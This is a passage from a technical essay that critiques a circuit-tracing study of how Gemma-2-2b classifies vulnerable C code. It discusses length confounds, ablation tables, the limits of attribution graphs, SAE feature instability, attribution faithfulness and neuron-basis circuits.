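The 16% figure comes from one function and counts nodes in a graph, though the abstract presents it as the model using only 16% of its capacity. The graph includes only features that are already active, according to PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the software's download page. The 1,597 nodes are therefore probably those left after pruning. Since pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes on ordinary prompts, 16.1% is not unusually sparse.

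Al Atiiq and colleagues also note that the traced circuit narrows from 414 active nodes in layer 0 to 19 in layer 25, and they compare this to a human reviewer moving from syntax to judgment. A simpler explanation is that no attention layer follows the MLP in layer 25, so a feature there can affect the verdict only if it is at the last token. Features at every token in layer 0 can still contribute, because later attention layers can move their information to the last token. A traced graph will therefore tend to narrow towards the output whatever the model is computing.

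### Whether the heads recognize safe code

The claim that certain heads are safety detectors rests on a separate head score, because the attribution graph doesn't include attention heads as nodes. The score shows that a head's attention differs between two groups of functions, but it doesn't include the model's verdict. Sawant and Krejčí warn about this kind of inference, because attention shows where information may travel but not whether the prediction needs it. The paper lists its names for the heads, such as "Boundary Condition Focus" for L7-H6, as hypothesized roles. A plot shows that L5-H2 has sharp peaks on certain tokens in safe functions, but the paper doesn't say whether those tokens belong to checks.

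Function length could produce the same scores. A head that spreads its attention evenly over n tokens has an entropy of ln n, so its entropy is higher in longer functions and its largest weight is smaller. If the vulnerable functions had 400 tokens and the safe ones 200, such a head would score:

I = (1/400 − 1/200) + 0.5 · (ln 200 − ln 400) ≈ −0.35

It would look like a safety detector even though it treats every token alike. If vulnerable functions were 2.3 to 2.7 times as long as safe ones, that difference alone would produce scores of −0.41 to −0.49.

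Al Atiiq and colleagues don't control for length, but one of their measurements suggests that the vulnerable functions were much longer than the safe ones. The average number of active values per layer was 25,000 to 220,000 for vulnerable functions and 5,000 to 15,000 for safe ones. A hidden state in Gemma-2-2b has only 2,304 values, so these counts must be totals over many tokens, and a longer function will have a higher total even if the model processes each token in the same way. In the middle layers, the counts were three to five times as high for vulnerable functions, but the magnitude of the hidden-state vectors hardly differed between the classes in layers 4 to 23. Both results make sense if the vulnerable functions were simply longer.

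The study evidently didn't compare vulnerable functions with their own repaired versions, since those could hardly differ so much in length. Using PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions would remove most of that difference. If a head detects length checks, its attention should then sharpen when a repair adds one, with the largest weights on the tokens of the check.

### What the ablations changed

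Al Atiiq and colleagues also intervened on the model, which is better evidence than the scores. They started with functions that the model had classified correctly, so the initial accuracy was 100%, and then removed one component at a time. To remove a whole layer, they replaced its activations with their average over the dataset. To remove a neuron or head, they set its output to zero.

| Component removed | Vulnerable functions still called vulnerable | Safe functions still called safe |
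|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head L0-H2 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The table covers only one head, L0-H2, which ranked fifth, and there are no results for L5-H2, the main example of a safety detector. The theory is that the model classifies code as vulnerable when its safety detectors don't respond, so removing one should make safe code look vulnerable. Removing L0-H2 instead changed the verdict to safe for 38.5% of the vulnerable functions and to vulnerable for only 4.9% of the safe ones.

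Removing a head in layer 0 may do general damage that hides the head's specific role, because its output feeds every later layer. That would explain why the result contradicts the theory, but it would also mean the experiment can't support the theory.

The researchers appear to have tested 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions, since all the percentages fit those counts to within a tenth of a point. For example, 5 of 83 is 6.0% and 144 of 222 is 64.9%. If these are all the functions the model classified correctly, it detected only 35% of the 236 vulnerable functions and recognized 94% of the 236 safe ones. It would have called 375 of the 472 functions safe.

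If so, the circuit would explain only about a third of the vulnerable functions, and the model's usual answer would be "safe". Al Atiiq and colleagues write that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it finds no familiar safety pattern, but they also describe a "safety default" in the ablation results. The counts fit a default of "safe" better. Vulnerable verdicts would then be the exception, and many kinds of damage to the model could return it to its usual answer.

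Removing layer 11, which the researchers consider essential for asserting that a flaw is present, left the model flagging 6.0% of the vulnerable functions and 35.1% of the safe ones. Removing layer 7 produced a similar reversal, with rates of 19.3% and 36.9%. If the removals had only erased information about vulnerability, the model should have flagged both groups at the same rate. Perhaps it still distinguished them by some other property, such as length, and flagged the wrong group more often. Or it may have stopped giving usable answers, which the researchers then counted as errors. The paper doesn't give the prompt or explain how unclear answers were scored, so either explanation is possible.

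Removing 20 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, changed about half of the vulnerable verdicts but left 94.1% of the safe ones intact. Removing 20 other neurons that are about as active would test whether the effect is specific to the original 20. Al Atiiq and colleagues report no such control, which matters because Tahimic and Cheng's experiment on code writing showed that blocking even an unrelated direction can break correct solutions. The four layers also lack a comparison, because the table contains none of the other 22. Al Atiiq and colleagues also appear to have selected and tested the neurons on the same collection of functions, so it isn't known how well the result carries over to new code.

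In a further experiment, the researchers injected the model's average activation on safe functions while it processed vulnerable ones. This changed fewer than 20% of verdicts at layers 0 to 9 and more than 45% at layer 14. They conclude that the early layers mainly process syntax and that layer 14 is the critical one for the decision. Yet removing layer 6 had changed 72% of the vulnerable verdicts, and removing layer 7 had changed 81%. These results can both be right, because a layer may be necessary for a later decision without containing a direction that changes it. Neither experiment alone can locate where the model reaches its verdict.

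A direct test of the theory would use the two versions of `greet`. If the head really detects safety checks, switching it off should make the model more likely to call the repaired version vulnerable, and should hardly affect the vulnerable version, which has no check to detect. Copying the head's output from the repaired version into the vulnerable one should make the model less likely to call the latter vulnerable, much as the California features changed "Austin" to "Sacramento".

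### What an attribution graph leaves out

Circuit tracing also has limits that better controls would not remove. The transcoder only approximates the original activations, with an error of about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku in Ameisen and colleagues' largest runs. The graph represents this error as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. If an important path goes through an error node, researchers can't trace it back any further.

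Unusual inputs make this worse. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malicious software, using scrambled capitals and misspelled words. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model recognized the request. Source code with rare function names and project-specific macros could cause similar trouble if the transcoder's training data included little of it.

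Attention causes a different problem. The graph treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows that information moved from one token to another but not why. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It didn't show how the model identified 1945, the year next to that letter, as correct, because that step happened in the calculation of the attention weights.

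Vulnerability detection probably involves this kind of step. To detect the overflow in `greet`, a model has to connect `strcpy` with the size of `buf`, which appears in an earlier line. A graph could show that information about the size reached the copy, but not whether this happened because `buf` was the destination or because `16` was the only number in the function. The two reasons would lead to the same verdict on `greet` but to different verdicts on a function with several buffers.

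The default graph also omits inactive features. In the earlier example with made-up weights, the length check switches off the danger feature in the repaired function, which is why the verdict is safe. But neither the danger feature nor the edge that suppressed it appears in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing related prompts and including features that are active in at least one of them. PrimeVul's pairs suit this approach because a feature that is active in the vulnerable version and inactive in the repair is a natural candidate to include.

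### Whether a circuit belongs to the model or to the method

Researchers can get different circuits for the same behaviour by changing the tool. For one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues built one graph with a cross-layer transcoder and another with a separate transcoder for each layer. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long in the first graph and 3.7 in the second. On a similar prompt, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The shorter version is easier to read, but if the original model passes the information along in stages, it describes a computation that the model doesn't perform.

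Features can also be narrower than the concept researchers have in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Likewise, a circuit found on one vulnerable function might contain a feature for unchecked copies only in network code, which would be missing from a circuit for the same flaw in an image library.

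In *Intrinsic Structure*, Dhor and Chen (2026) ask which properties of a circuit belong to the model itself. They point out that sparse autoencoders with different random seeds or numbers of features find materially different features in the same hidden states. They argue that this follows from the training objective, which rewards a faithful and sparse reconstruction at one layer but has no term for how the model uses the hidden state next.

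An alternative approach treats the layers as steps in time and describes the change from one layer to the next with a single matrix that acts on functions of the hidden state. The matrix's eigenvalues describe how strongly certain patterns grow or shrink from layer to layer. Under the paper's assumptions, the eigenvalues don't depend on the coordinates researchers choose, and the error in estimating them from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, so four times as much data halves the error. The estimates converged for all three models tested, including Gemma-2-2b, and reached the predicted rate for Qwen3-8B-Base.

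But the result is hard to interpret. When a model had to work out who receives something in a sentence, the patterns behind the eigenvalues predicted the effects of ablations worse than principal components did, which are the directions in which the hidden states vary most. The method also classified two copies of one architecture, trained from different seeds, as different. Dhor and Chen conclude that the structure researchers can identify reliably differs from the structure people can interpret. The eigenvalues could identify a detector, but they would not show what it does with `strcpy`.

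Even within one dictionary, a feature that is active on a text may become inactive when the text is rephrased with the same meaning. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied this in sparse autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input. They measured a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it stays active after such a rephrasing. For rare features in GPT-2, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. Reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, improved over the same range, so choosing autoencoders by that measure would have favoured the less reliable ones.

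The cause was that feature scores are close together near the cutoff. With a larger k, the lowest-scoring feature kept often scores almost the same as the highest-scoring one left out, so a small change in wording can reverse their order. Features closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Extra training to keep the original features ranked above their competitors raised sensitivity by 8.83 percentage points, which recovered only part of the loss.

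If a circuit contains five rare features with a sensitivity of 0.5 each, and they drop out independently, all five remain in only about 3% of rephrased inputs. Common features were much more stable, with a sensitivity of 0.956 or higher at the dictionary sizes compared, but features for specific flaws are probably rare. Huang and colleagues tested ordinary text. The equivalent test for code would be to rename variables or change the layout, and a circuit for detecting overflows should remain intact after either change.

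### Attribution scores compared with measured effects

The edges of an attribution graph are importance scores for internal components, so they can mislead for some of the same reasons as token scores. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared such scores with the effects of interventions in GPT-2 Small, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews. They trained a probe to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and scored each feature's contribution with SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method. Then they changed the features one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" shifted.

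With a nonlinear probe, the three methods agreed with each other fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. Agreement between methods does not prove that any of them is right, however, and their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effect, meaning whether a feature makes the output more positive or more negative, were close to zero or slightly negative, and none was statistically significant.

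The comparison is partly unfair to the methods because they explained the probe's prediction, while the interventions measured the language model's own output. If the model doesn't use the features that the probe relies on, even scores that explained the probe perfectly would fail this test. Yan and Yao found a similar mismatch between probes and interventions for attention heads.

Ameisen and colleagues got better results for their graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. But accuracy declined with distance. One layer after an intervention, the original model and the local replacement model changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over more layers, especially in the size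 of the changes, so a graph is more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain from a token to the verdict.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the affected features with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the AUROC was 0.520, barely better than chance. This is a bad sign for vulnerability detection, because many flaws consist of something missing. For example, the features that the length check activates in the repaired `greet` would not be active in the version without the check, which is the code that needs explaining. However, the experiment tested sentiment in a small model, so the result may not carry over to code.

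### Circuits in ordinary neurons

Some of these obstacles come from the replacement model, and it may not be necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits directly in a model's own neurons. They tested them with two measures, which compare the model's behaviour when parts of it are set to their average activation:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

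completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

Here m measures how strongly the model's output favors the right answer, and "nothing" means the model with all the components under study set to their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For a detector, m could be the logit for "vulnerable" minus the logit for "safe". If this difference is 2.0 in the full model, −1.0 with all those components set to their averages, 1.4 with only the circuit and −0.4 without it, faithfulness is 0.8 and completeness is 0.2.

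Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that require choosing between a singular and a plural verb. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect values on both measures, as few as with sparse-autoencoder features. Earlier researchers had needed far more neurons because they measured the MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before that point made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a method related to layer-wise relevance propagation, which closed the remaining gap with sparse-autoencoder features. In a version of the Dallas example, small groups of neurons carried the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

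Circuits made of the original model's neurons have no error nodes and don't depend on a dictionary that varies with the random seed. The method still holds attention weights fixed when it calculates its scores, so it doesn't explain why information moves between tokens. Choosing a verb form is also much simpler than judging whether a buffer can overflow, since it depends mainly on whether one earlier noun is singular or plural. If neurons and sparse features give equally faithful circuits for one behaviour, passing these tests doesn't show which description is right.

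The result makes it more plausible that 20 neurons could have a large effect on Gemma-2-2b's verdicts. But Arora and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, while Al Atiiq and colleagues selected them by how much their activity differed between vulnerable and safe code. Arora and colleagues also evaluated their circuits on held-out sentences, and checked whether each circuit was sufficient by replacing the activity of all other neurons with its average. Al Atiiq and colleagues removed components but did not run the model with only the proposed circuit intact. A sufficiency test for vulnerability detection should use pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, and the circuit should preserve both the verdict on each function and the difference between the two verdicts.
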